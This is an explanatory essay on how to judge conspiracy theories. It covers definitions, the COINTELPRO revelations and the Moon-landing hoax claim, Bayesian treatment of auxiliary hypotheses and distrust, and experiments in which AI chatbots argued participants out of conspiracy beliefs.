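# Judging Conspiracy Claims and Other Contested Hypotheses: Why They Survive Contrary Evidence and When They Deserve an Open Mind

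## What conspiracy claims are, and how evidence should change belief

In a conspiracy, several people secretly work together toward an end widely seen as harmful or illegitimate. A conspiracy theory is an explanation that gives a conspiracy a central role, such as the theory that a president's aides ordered a burglary and then hid their part in it. Some conspiracy theories are true and many are false. Historians, philosophers, psychologists and political scientists study them but do not fully agree on what the term should mean.

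Some other contested claims are conspiracy-adjacent, meaning that they need not allege a conspiracy but rely on concealment or corrupt authorities to explain why the evidence is missing or contrary. For example, the claim that a certain herb cures cancer involves no plot. But if trials find no effect and a believer answers that drug companies bought the researchers, the claim now depends on one.

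Both sorts of claim usually compete with an official account, the explanation given by institutions people normally rely on, such as courts, health agencies or accident investigators. The official account can also allege a conspiracy. After a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, prosecutors argued that Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols had secretly planned the attack. According to a popular rival theory, federal agents had been watching the plotters, lost track of them and covered up the blunder. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999), which started much of the current philosophical debate, treats cases like this as one conspiracy theory against another.

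### The neutral and the pejorative definition

Keeley defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event by "the significant causal agency of a relatively small group of persons" acting in secret. This definition leaves open whether the explanation is a good one. Everyday usage is more negative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* quotes a 2019 Wikipedia entry that reserved the term for cases "when other explanations are more probable". That definition excludes the Watergate scandal, in which President Nixon's men did conspire. The most minimal neutral definition is too broad, since it includes the explanation of a surprise party. Requiring the conspirators to have a harmful or illegitimate end excludes the party but still includes Watergate.

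In *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, Napolitano and Reuter (2021) ran five studies of how negatively people ordinarily use the term. They asked 50 people for three conditions that something must meet to be a conspiracy theory. Roughly 70% gave at least one answer that marked the theory as defective, such as "untrue" or "far-fetched", and about a third used words like "crazy". Eleven people mentioned a cover-up, and only four mentioned a conspiracy. Napolitano and Reuter also collected 68,640 Reddit comments and found that 25 of the 50 most common adjectives directly before "conspiracy theory" were negative, compared with 6 for "theory" alone.

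Napolitano and Reuter's most telling experiment used a version of Watergate set in Argentina in the 1980s. Participants read that burglars had stolen documents from a political party, and that a claim soon followed that the president had ordered the crime and tried to cover it up. Some participants learned that the claim was true, others that it was false. Although the alleged plot was identical, participants mostly called the claim a conspiracy theory when they learned it was false and mostly declined to when they learned it was true. (Napolitano and Reuter also report that it made no significant difference whether most Argentinians believed the claim, but the F value and p-value they print for that test are inconsistent with each other.) In another study, people thought the label fit the idea that aliens had built an Inca temple, even when the story included no secrecy.

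For about two-thirds of English speakers in these small online samples, then, the pejorative sense is the main one. But it is of little use for judging a claim. Participants could apply it because the experimenters had told them whether the claims were true, and nobody supplies that information outside the laboratory. If "false" is part of the definition, the definition already settles whether a given conspiracy theory is true. A person who calls an open allegation "just a conspiracy theory" therefore seems to be giving a reason for rejecting it, but has only said that they reject it.

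Some philosophers fear that officials exploit this slide to silence justified accusations. The evidence for that fear is thin. Napolitano and Reuter discuss experiments by the psychologist Michael Wood, who found that calling an allegation a conspiracy theory did not lower belief in it. But Wood mainly compared that label with "corruption allegation", which also suggests something unproven, so the question is still open.

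Napolitano and Reuter want to keep "conspiracy theory" for explanations with specific faults in their evidence or reasoning, and to use "conspiratorial explanation" as the neutral term. This would work well enough if everybody used the terms that way. But in proposing a neutral term, they also concede the main point, that people need some word for a theory about a plot before they know whether to believe it.

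Napolitano had earlier proposed a different definition, which located the fault in the believer. Under this definition, a conspiracy theory is a self-insulated belief in a conspiracy, meaning that no contrary evidence could lower the believer's confidence. Duetz (2022), in *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, replies with the case of Koos, modeled on a real former follower of QAnon, the theory that Donald Trump is fighting a secret ring of powerful child abusers. Koos explains away every objection for two years, but inconsistencies accumulate and he begins to doubt. Since evidence could lower his confidence, his belief was never fully self-insulated, so by Napolitano's definition it was never a conspiracy theory. Yet everyone would call QAnon a conspiracy theory, regardless of who believes it or how. Duetz adds that researchers who exclude people like Koos lose the cases from which they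 could learn what changes minds.

I think Duetz is right about the word, and that most readers would agree, because a theory is different from the way somebody clings to it.

 Self-insulation remains a real way of going wrong, and a neutral definition leaves room to study it.

A neutral definition of conspiracy theories leaves open how often they are true. Gong, Phoenix and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy thinking in American politics*, call them "epistemically risky", meaning that they are not always false but are, as a group, more prone to falsity than other beliefs. This is a factual claim, which people can test only if the definition does not already assume it.

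### One confirmed, one refuted

In early 1971 a group of peace activists around Philadelphia felt sure that the FBI was illegally spying on opponents of the Vietnam War and on civil rights groups, but they had no documents. On the night of March 8, they broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, took its files and later sent copies to the press. In WGBH's *The Secret Burglary That Exposed J. Edgar Hoover's FBI* (2014), Bonnie Raines, one of the burglars, recalls wanting to "document what many of us knew was happening".

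The documents confirmed them. The FBI had opened files on people who had merely written to newspapers against the war, and was encouraging agents to place informants in black schools and churches. WHYY's *After exposing FBI’s agenda against left in ’71, burglars leave the shadows* quotes a memorandum that recommended making activists feel that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". The FBI soon confirmed that the documents were authentic, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Stolen Reports Reveal FBI Undercover Activities*.

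Some of the papers also bore an unfamiliar caption, COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". NBC reporter Carl Stern sued to find out what it meant, and the Justice Department released some of the documents in 1973. A Senate committee then went through more than 20,000 pages of FBI records. Its staff report, the US Senate's *COINTELPRO* (1976), describes covert action from 1956 to 1971 to "disrupt" and "neutralize" domestic groups. Headquarters approved 2,370 separate actions. Agents sent anonymous letters accusing people's spouses of infidelity, tried to get targets fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. The FBI classed the nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organisation, as a "Hate Group".

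The burglars had suspected surveillance and intimidation, but revelations over the next five years also included organised sabotage on a scale they had no way of documenting. Their case also illustrates a distinction Keeley insists on, between whether a claim is true and whether a person has good enough grounds to believe it. The claim of illegal spying was already true in February 1971, but by April a stranger had better reason to accept it.

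By contrast, the evidence has counted against the claim that the Moon landing was faked. Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* (2025) describes a version in which the film director Stanley Kubrick shot the 1969 landing in a studio. But the Apollo crews brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, which laboratories in many countries have examined, while Soviet robot probes of the same era returned only about 300 grams. Cameras on orbiting spacecraft, one of them Indian, have since photographed the equipment the astronauts left behind. The Soviet Union was following the missions and would have gained enormously by exposing a fake, yet it never disputed the landings. Observatories still bounce lasers off reflectors at the Apollo sites, but this is weaker evidence than people often suppose, because Soviet robots put reflectors on the Moon too.

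### Credence, priors and Bayes' rule

The remark about reflectors depends on a general way of thinking about evidence that uses three terms. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so a credence of 0.3 in a claim means treating it as 30% likely. A person's prior is their credence before considering a given piece of evidence. Priors often come from base rates, which are how often claims of a given kind turn out to be true or events of a given kind occur.

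The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose an agency denies a cover-up. A guilty agency would very probably deny it, so the denial fits the theory, but an innocent agency would deny it too. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the denial should barely change anyone's belief in either direction.

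Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, combines the prior with the likelihood ratio. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true set against the probability that it is false:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 1% chance that officials are hiding contamination in the city's water, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A water engineer then publicly complains of falsified tests, and the resident judges such a complaint ten times as likely if there is a cover-up as if there is none. Multiplying the prior odds by 10 gives posterior odds of 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%.

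This figure is much lower than many people expect, and counting cases shows why. Imagine 10,000 such cities, 100 of them with a cover-up. If engineers complain in half of those 100 and in 5% of the other 9,900, 50 complaints will come from cities with a cover-up and 495 from cities without one. Fifty out of 545 is again about 9%. Complaints are much more common where there is a cover-up, but so many more cities have no cover-up that most complaints come from them.

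A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 10, independent of the first, raises the resident's credence to just over 50%, and a third raises it to about 91%. If the second complaint only repeats the first, its ratio is near 1 and the credence should stay at about 9%. The Media files were far stronger evidence. Authentic FBI papers describing surveillance of dissenters would be close to impossible if no such surveillance had taken place, so the ratio was enormous. The FBI's confirmation that the papers were authentic mattered so much because forgery was the obvious way they could exist if the claim was false.

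This arithmetic takes the prior and the likelihoods as given, and the hard arguments are mostly about those. With the same ratio of 10, a person who starts at 10% ends at about 53%, while a person who starts at 0.01% ends at about 0.1%. They can agree on the strength of the evidence, calculate correctly, and still reach different conclusions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher M R. X. Dentith thinks people usually set the prior for conspiracy theories too low, because they underestimate how often conspiracies have occurred. Someone who gives more weight to the number of false accusations will start lower, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which starting point is right.

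Likelihoods are no easier to estimate. Police stopped McVeigh after the Oklahoma City bombing because his car had no licence plates, and one sceptical author, whom Keeley quotes, found this absurd behaviour for a fleeing bomber. It may be, but the comparison also needs the probability that McVeigh would drive without plates if he were an unwitting dupe, and that is not high either. Nobody has statistics on such things, so the likelihood ratio is a judgement, and writing it as a number mainly lets other people see it and argue with it.

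### Three separate questions

Even a well-founded credence settles only how probable a claim is. Whether the claim is worth investigating also depends on what is at stake, what an inquiry would cost and whether it could find anything. If there is a 9% chance that water is poisoned, we should not believe that it is, but we have good reason to test it. The claim's public standing depends heavily on evidence that others can check. It covers whether a newspaper may report the claim as fact, whether a textbook should present it as a serious rival to the official account, and whether anyone should publicly accuse named people.

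People often infer one of these from another. They hear that a claim is improbable and conclude that nobody should look into it, or they hear that it deserves an inquiry and conclude that it deserves equal coverage. In February 1971, the suspicion about the FBI was well worth a congressional investigation, but a newspaper would have been wrong to print it as established fact just because the burglars were privately certain of it. The Washington Post published the story a month later, after it had received the documents.

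## Why contrary evidence can leave a conspiracy belief almost untouched

The Media files convinced strangers because the FBI itself confirmed they were authentic. Evidence about an alleged plot rarely comes with such confirmation. Most of it reaches the public through officials, witnesses and experts, and a person who suspects the plot often suspects them as well. Such a person can reason correctly about strong contrary evidence and still believe in the plot almost as firmly as before.

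### What a failed prediction refutes

Astronomers faced the underlying problem when Uranus did not quite follow the orbit that Newton's theory of gravitation predicted. In 1845 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would explain the irregularities, and a year later observers found Neptune (Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*). The failed prediction had depended on both Newton's theory and the false assumption that astronomers knew of every planet large enough to affect Uranus's orbit.

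An auxiliary hypothesis is a supporting assumption that links a main claim to what people should observe. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics always tests a whole group of hypotheses, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all beliefs about the world. The resulting Duhem-Quine thesis holds that evidence never tests a claim in isolation. Anyone can therefore keep a theory after a failed prediction by giving up an auxiliary hypothesis instead.

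Le Verrier tried the same thing again when Mercury's orbit didn't match predictions, and proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Many astronomers reported seeing it, and he died convinced that it existed. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. The Duhem-Quine thesis explains why both rescues were possible, but we need further criteria to tell a good rescue from a bad one.

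With conspiracy theories, the auxiliary hypothesis usually concerns somebody's honesty. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, discuss the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A photograph of Gates getting vaccinated counts against the theory only if the syringe held vaccine, and a believer can answer that Gates bribed the nurse to fill it with salt water. Poth and Dolega analyse Watergate in the same way. When Nixon's administration denied involvement in the burglary, people who suspected a plot could keep their suspicion by doubting the denials, and the White House tapes later proved them right.

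### How the blame divides

Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, used Bayes' rule to work out how far a person's confidence in each of two beliefs should fall when a prediction fails and either belief could be at fault. Gershman then applied his answer to everyday beliefs, and Poth and Dolega applied it to conspiracy theories.

Call the main claim H and the auxiliary hypothesis A. Suppose that some piece of evidence, E, cannot occur if H and A are both true, and that it bears on H in no other way. Learning E then amounts to learning that H and A are not both true, and Bayes' rule gives:

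**P(H after E) = P(H) × [1 − P(A given H)] ÷ [1 − P(A given H) × P(H)]**

The first bracket is the probability of the evidence if H is true. H and A together rule the evidence out, so a person who accepts H can expect to see it only if A is false. The second bracket is the probability of the evidence overall.

Confidence in H falls whenever such evidence arrives, unless the person was already certain of H or already sure that A is false if H is true. But it can fall very little when the person holds H firmly and doubts A, because the evidence then counts mostly against A. Gershman accepts that people sometimes believe what suits them, but he stresses that a perfectly impartial reasoner with the same priors would resist the evidence just as much.

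### The same clean records, seen by a believer and a doubter

Suppose a resident is 80% confident in H, the hypothesis that city officials are hiding contamination in the water. She is only 30% confident in A, the hypothesis that the city water office's records are honest. She distrusts the office because of an old scandal over its budget, so for her H and A are independent. Learning whether H is true would not, by itself, change her opinion of the records.

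The office now publishes its test records, which show no contamination. If there were a plot and the records were honest, they would show contamination, so clean records are impossible in that case. Clean records are certain in the other three cases, because either there is nothing to find or a dishonest office has hidden it. The resident's credences in the four possibilities change as follows.

| Possibility | Before | After clean records |
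|---|---|---|
| Plot, honest records | 0.24 | 0 |
| Plot, dishonest records | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| No plot, honest records | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| No plot, dishonest records | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The evidence eliminates the top row. The other three rows add up to 0.76, so she divides each by 0.76 to make the total 1 again. Her credence in the plot falls only from 0.80 to 0.74. Her trust in the records, which is the sum of the two rows with honest records, falls from 0.30 to 0.08.

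A neighbour starts with a credence of 0.10 in the plot and 0.90 in the honesty of the records. The same clean records lower his credence in the plot to 0.01, but his trust in the office falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Both residents have followed Bayes' rule exactly and become less confident of the plot. Yet they now disagree slightly more about the plot than they did at the start, and much more about whether to trust the water office.

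Her distrust of the records does more to preserve her belief in the plot than her initial confidence in it. If she had held the same 0.80 credence in the plot but trusted the records at 0.90, she would have dropped to 0.29. If the neighbour had trusted the records at only 0.30, he would have gone from 0.10 to just 0.07. In the odds formula, when H and A are independent, the likelihood ratio of the clean records is 1 minus the person's trust in them. The ratio is 0.7 for her, which makes the records weak evidence against the plot, and 0.1 for him, which makes them strong evidence. Poth and Dolega make the same point about the Gates photograph, noting that someone who began with great trust in healthcare workers would have to give up most of their belief in the plot.

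Now the office publishes a second set of clean records. The resident's credence stays at exactly 0.74, and a hundred more clean reports would not change it. She has already ruled out the combination of a plot and an honest office, and in every remaining possibility she fully expected the office to report clean water.

Then a university laboratory, which she trusts at 0.90 and considers independent of the city, also finds the water clean. Her credence in the plot drops from 0.74 to 0.22, and her trust in the laboratory falls to 0.70. Her trust in the water office recovers from 0.08 to 0.23, since she had lowered it sharply because of a plot she now doubts.

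So more evidence from a source the believer already distrusts may not weaken the belief at all, while a single report from a source they trust can weaken it considerably. The believer must see the new source as independent of the distrusted one. If the resident thought that the mayor controlled the laboratory, its report would persuade her no more than another one from the water office. People who defend an official account by listing the many agencies that endorse it often overlook that a believer may regard all those agencies as one source.

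Distrust can also spread from one theory to the next. After the first clean records, the resident's trust in the water office is 0.08, so its denials will hardly sway her when she hears another allegation against it. Poth and Dolega use this link to interpret a survey by Michael Wood and colleagues about the death of Osama bin Laden. People who suspected a cover-up were more likely to agree that bin Laden was already dead when American forces reached his compound, and also more likely to agree that he was alive. A person who thinks the government is lying may reasonably find each claim less far-fetched than other people do, though nobody can sensibly be confident of both. Critics of the survey doubt that its participants firmly believed either one.

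Repeated contrary evidence will bring a belief down in the long run only if some of it comes through a source that the believer still trusts. As the second set of clean records shows, once a believer no longer trusts a source at all, its further reports do not disconfirm anything. Poth and Dolega are therefore too optimistic when they argue that because each disconfirmation lowers a belief at least a little, repeated contrary evidence must eventually bring it down.

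### The assumption of perfect concealment

The example also assumes that a dishonest office always produces clean records. Suppose instead that dishonest officials let a bad reading through in one year out of five. The first clean report would then lower the resident's belief from 0.80 to 0.69 instead of 0.74. More importantly, later reports from the same distrusted office would also lower it, because each clean year is slightly less likely if the office is hiding something. After ten clean reports, her belief would be down to 0.23, even without the laboratory's results.

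Total resistance to contrary evidence therefore requires both distrust and the belief that the conspirators never make mistakes. Gershman calls the general version of this belief the consistency assumption, which means that a person considers only replacement hypotheses that would make the evidence practically certain. He argues that people tend to think this way. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that it sometimes failed by chance. Adults also seem to prefer explanations that leave nothing to chance.

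Poth and Dolega suggest that an unusually strong preference of this sort might make some people prone to conspiracy theories. That is plausible, but their paper is theoretical and has no data from believers. Their model shows that a person could resist evidence in this way without breaking the rules of probability. It does not show how many believers reason like the resident, and some surely just ignore what they don't want to hear.

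### Napolitano's charge of self-insulation

The resident changed her mind when a source she trusted contradicted her. Napolitano's *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation* (2021), which introduced the self-insulation definition that Duetz criticised, describes believers who would not change theirs. They treat the plot itself as a reason to dismiss any contrary evidence that could turn up in normal circumstances, which exclude time travel and all-knowing oracles. Napolitano argues that holding a belief in this way is always irrational.

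Under Bayes' rule, contrary evidence can leave a credence unchanged for only two reasons. One is certainty, since a credence of 1 stays at 1 whatever the evidence. But nobody can reasonably be certain that a secret plot exists, and if someone were, their certainty, rather than the supposed cover-up, would protect the belief.

The other reason is that the evidence may be irrelevant, meaning it is equally likely whether the theory is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1). Keeley pointed out that conspirators, unlike planets or molecules, try to mislead investigators, so a believer has some reason to expect misleading evidence. Napolitano replies that this expectation could make all contrary evidence irrelevant only if the theory were extremely vague, and compares two theories about the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the vague one, some group was behind the attacks and is hiding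 the truth. Every possible finding is compatible with this theory, so none supports it. Doubting the official account is also not in itself a reason to believe in a particular plot.

The specific theory is that government officials demolished the Twin Towers with nano-thermite, an incendiary material, hidden in the steel beams. People can check this theory because, if it were true, investigators should have found enough residue, and somebody would have had to bring an enormous quantity of the material into the buildings unnoticed. When the residue does not turn up, the theory becomes less probable, but a believer can add that the investigators lied, and then that the engineers who agree with them lied too. Napolitano thinks somebody who keeps altering the theory like this is no longer responding to the evidence.

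A believer might reply that the conspirators read the theory and changed their behaviour to defeat its predictions. Napolitano accepts that this may sometimes happen, but conspirators cannot change how a building fell in 2001. And if they could interfere with every possible test, the sensible response would be to suspend judgement, because nobody could find out the truth.

A believer might have good reasons for distrust. Napolitano gives the example of Anna, who thinks that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding it. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust doctors, scientists and the press, she could rationally ignore what they told her. But her belief would then not be a conspiracy theory in Napolitano's sense, because she would be dismissing what they said because of her earlier distrust, not because of the supposed plot. If she had trusted them until they disagreed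 with her, and then decided that they must be part of the plot, her belief would be a conspiracy theory and would be irrational.

This account is closer to the Bayesian model than it sounds, even though the resident in that model trusted the laboratory less because it disagreed with her. Napolitano requires only that new testimony from a source Anna had no reason to suspect should lower her confidence at least slightly. The resident meets this condition, since the report made her far less sure of the plot as well as somewhat less trusting of the laboratory. A person who heard the same report, decided that the laboratory was lying and kept their confidence in the plot at 0.74 would be wrong according to both accounts.

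The word "always" depends heavily on the definition, which excludes anyone with good independent grounds for distrust. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) similarly proposes defining conspiracy theories as theories that the testimony of better-informed people undermines. This definition makes it true that conspiracy theories as a class deserve initial suspicion, a view called generalism. Under either definition, someone who hears a new allegation still has to find out whether it belongs to the class before applying the conclusion.

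### The particularist reply

Particularists hold that people must judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. They argue that critics who call conspiracy theories "self-sealing" treat three different claims as one.

The charge that conspiracy believers resist contrary evidence can mean three things. The first is that they resist it to some degree. This is true, but scientists do too, and Newton's followers were right to keep his theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted path. The second is that a believer could in principle explain away any evidence by inventing a bigger cover-up. This is also true, but according to the Duhem-Quine thesis, any theory can be protected from contrary evidence in a similar way. The third, and the damaging one, is that believers actually dismiss all contrary evidence, however implausible the cover-up has to become. Anyone who did this would be irrational,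 but critics have not shown that most believers do.

The evidence for the damaging claim seems weak. Napolitano appeals mainly to the frustration of arguing with a conspiracy theorist who has an answer for everything. Believers complain of the same frustration with opponents who, as they see it, ignore a long record of official deceit. Some of that record is real. In the 1990s, the chemist Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable and slanted work at the FBI's crime laboratory, so a defendant who questioned its findings had some reason to do so. People can also defend an official account in a self-insulated way, by dismissing every anomaly as a mistake and every critic as a crank.

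Particularists add that believers sometimes change their minds. When believers in experiments discussed their theory with an AI chatbot, their confidence in it fell by about a fifth on average. This counts against the idea that all believers are immune to evidence, but the average could fall that much even if a sizeable minority were not persuaded at all. A modest drop is also compatible with Napolitano's definition, which includes beliefs that evidence can weaken only to a certain point.

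Napolitano concedes that only empirical research could show how many believers in the best-known theories are self-insulated. So the two sides largely agree about what would be irrational but disagree about how common it is, and neither has the figures. Without them, it would be a mistake to assume that no evidence could change a believer's mind just because the theory involves a cover-up.

A related criticism concerns the content of the theories rather than the people who believe them. Boudry and Hofhuis (2023), in *On Epistemic Black Holes*, describe belief systems that posit intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection. Believers in such a system should expect to find no evidence for it, so finding none does not trouble them. In a conference talk, Clarke (2026) asks how an appeal to a cover-up differs from an ordinary auxiliary hypothesis, since Napolitano's explanation depends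 on there being a difference.

The hypothesis that Neptune existed required a planet of a certain mass in a certain part of the sky, and observers could have looked there and found nothing. Finding nothing can't count against a cover-up by people who control every source and never slip up. But many alleged cover-ups are much more limited, with a few named people, one set of files and some chance of exposure. These can be tested more like the Neptune hypothesis, which is a reason to ask how much concealment a particular theory needs before dismissing it.

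### People also invent explanations about strangers

If only conspiracy believers resisted evidence in this way, other people should readily drop a first impression once the facts contradict it. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado tested this in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (2024) by repeating and extending an unpublished study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their 119 participants read a personality sketch of a student called Tom W., which a psychologist had supposedly written when Tom was finishing high school. It described him as intelligent, orderly and rather mechanical, with little sympathy for other people. Participants were told that the sketch was based on tests of uncertain validity.

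Participants ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. Then they learned that he was training to teach disabled children, and they had to explain how this fitted with the sketch. The easiest explanation was that the sketch was wrong, but only 8% of participants gave it, even though the instructions had practically invited it. Three-quarters instead invented something new about Tom, such as that he "may have had some trouble growing up and wants to help other children".

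The result was less lopsided with other stories. In one about people's behaviour in a workplace, 42% doubted the original report and 47% invented an auxiliary hypothesis, such as a secret affair between the chief executive and a colleague. In a story about physical events, 60% doubted the report and 35% invented a hypothesis. Kahneman and Tversky had found that fewer than 20% of people questioned the original information. Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that they found the same "across all domains", but in their own figures only the story about Tom reproduced that result.

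Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest that people revise beliefs about the physical world more easily because those beliefs matter less to their identity. This explanation fits the design poorly, since Tom W. was a stranger with no connection to anyone's identity. The study also used only one story of each type, so the difference may come from the particular stories. In the physical story, 9% of participants had ranked the true outcome as the most likely from the start, which suggests it was less surprising.

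A second experiment made the contradiction even easier to resolve. In one story, an anonymous blog post linked a political candidate to corruption, and a respected news outlet then refuted it with testimony from people who had been present. The simplest response was to reject the blog post, and 35% did so. Slightly more, 38%, invented an auxiliary hypothesis that let them keep part of both reports. Across all combinations of strong and weak sources, people invented one in 27% of cases, and the credibility of the sources made no detectable difference. But the experiment had only 29 participants, far too few to show that credibility does not matter.

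Neither experiment selected people for their belief in conspiracy theories, and none of the participants had anything to lose by changing their minds. Even so, they often added to a story rather than take back part of it. A believer who explains away contrary evidence is therefore doing something quite ordinary, although the claim that a nurse was bribed needs much more explanation than the claim that a student had an unhappy childhood.

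## What experiments show about changing believers' minds

Napolitano left it to experiments to determine how many believers would keep their beliefs whatever the evidence. For years the best-known result on correcting false beliefs suggested that corrections could strengthen them. In a 2010 study, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had people read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq. Some versions added a correction saying that Iraq had held no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely than conservatives who did not to say that Iraq had possessed such weapons. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

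The backfire effect did not hold up as a general rule. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. Most people moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side.

In experiments, people who believe conspiracy theories have usually not changed their minds much. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to weaken such beliefs. About half were priming tasks, which put people in a certain frame of mind, such as an analytical one, before asking what they believe. Ten of the 15 made a significant difference, but mostly a small one. According to *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), reviews of corrections in general also show that they reliably have some effect,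 but it is typically modest and often shrinks or vanishes among the most committed believers.

### Arguments tailored to the believer

Most earlier corrections used the same text for everyone. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that this was why those corrections had so little effect. Two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a committed believer often knows more about it than the person arguing back. An AI language model can respond to whatever reasons each person gives.

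Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summed up each theory in a statement, and participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers kept only the people who leaned towards believing their statement. These participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI over about eight minutes. The AI argued against the theory with some participants and discussed something unrelated with the rest.

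In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% among those who had an unrelated chat. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change from their ratings straight after the conversation. About 14% did not reply, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the dialogue would still have lowered belief by about 13 points more than the unrelated chat.

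The dialogue also lowered belief among committed believers, but by less than the average drop, which was between 12 and 17 points across the two experiments. Among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview, belief fell by about 6 points, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero. It fell by about 9 points among participants in the top tenth for conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect secret plots.

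### Removing one feature at a time

These dialogues differed from an ordinary correction in many ways. The AI was polite, seemed neutral and always had an answer, and any of these traits might have mattered more than its arguments. Costello and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, reported in *Just the Facts*, in which they changed one feature at a time. The experiments had 2,193 participants in total, including 1,290 in the first, which used GPT-4.

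| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
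| Took the first rating before participants set out their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| Told the AI to use no facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Two of these changes tested whether the way belief was measured explained the result, and it did not. One possibility was that people whose statement included their own evidence lowered their rating because one detail was wrong, while believing in the plot as much as ever. The other was that writing out the evidence shook or strengthened their confidence before the AI said anything.

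Only the ban on facts made a clear difference. Under the ban, the AI still told participants their theory was false, but used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of September 11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

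This is good evidence that people were responding to the arguments. It also makes it less likely that participants lowered their ratings to please the researchers. People who talked to an AI that didn't use facts could guess just as easily what the researchers hoped for, yet their ratings hardly changed.

The other rows are less informative because most versions had only about 130 participants. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so a friendly tone or a longer reply might still help a little. The ban also removed several things together, including facts, sources and logical rebuttals, so it doesn't show which matters most.

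The second experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points after a control chat about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. A third group read a single AI message that addressed their own reasons for believing, but they could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. After subtracting the control group's drop, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 101%.

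So most of the effect does not depend on conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might persuade believers about as well as the AI does if they had comparable evidence. Few people do, since a believer may bring up topics as varied as the melting point of steel and the shadows in a photograph of the 1969 Moon landing.

Participants don't have to regard the AI as an especially impartial judge for it to weaken their beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found similar reductions when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots weaken such beliefs despite, rather than because of, people seeing them as AI.

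Participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, as the model of blame and trust would predict. But even among people with fairly low trust in AI, belief fell by nearly 11 points. One possible reason is that believers who suspect the government or the drug companies do not automatically count a chatbot among the conspirators.

### How far believers moved

Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, though typically less strongly. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard dialogue in the first experiment, and 23.1% in the second. The figures were 5.7% when the AI could not use facts and 1.5% after the unrelated chat. In 2024, the figure after the dialogue was 27.4%.

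In the second experiment, average belief dropped from 80.5 to 65.9. If those numbers were one person's credences, Bayes' rule would imply evidence with a likelihood ratio of about one half. The evidence against a faked Moon landing is far stronger. The comparison is loose because these are averages over many people and theories. Still, participants seem to have given the arguments some weight, but much less than the best of them deserved.

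The samples were also selective. Of the 3,988 people who began the first experiment, Costello and colleagues removed 1,828 who did not describe a conspiracy belief. Those who remained were volunteers for paid online studies, better educated and less religious than Americans overall. They did not know the study was about conspiracy theories when they signed up, and few left once they found out. But people who think all such research is part of the plot probably don't volunteer for it.

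Participants in *Just the Facts* gave their second rating within minutes, with nobody around to contradict the AI. The study included no later follow-up, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the 2024 experiment.

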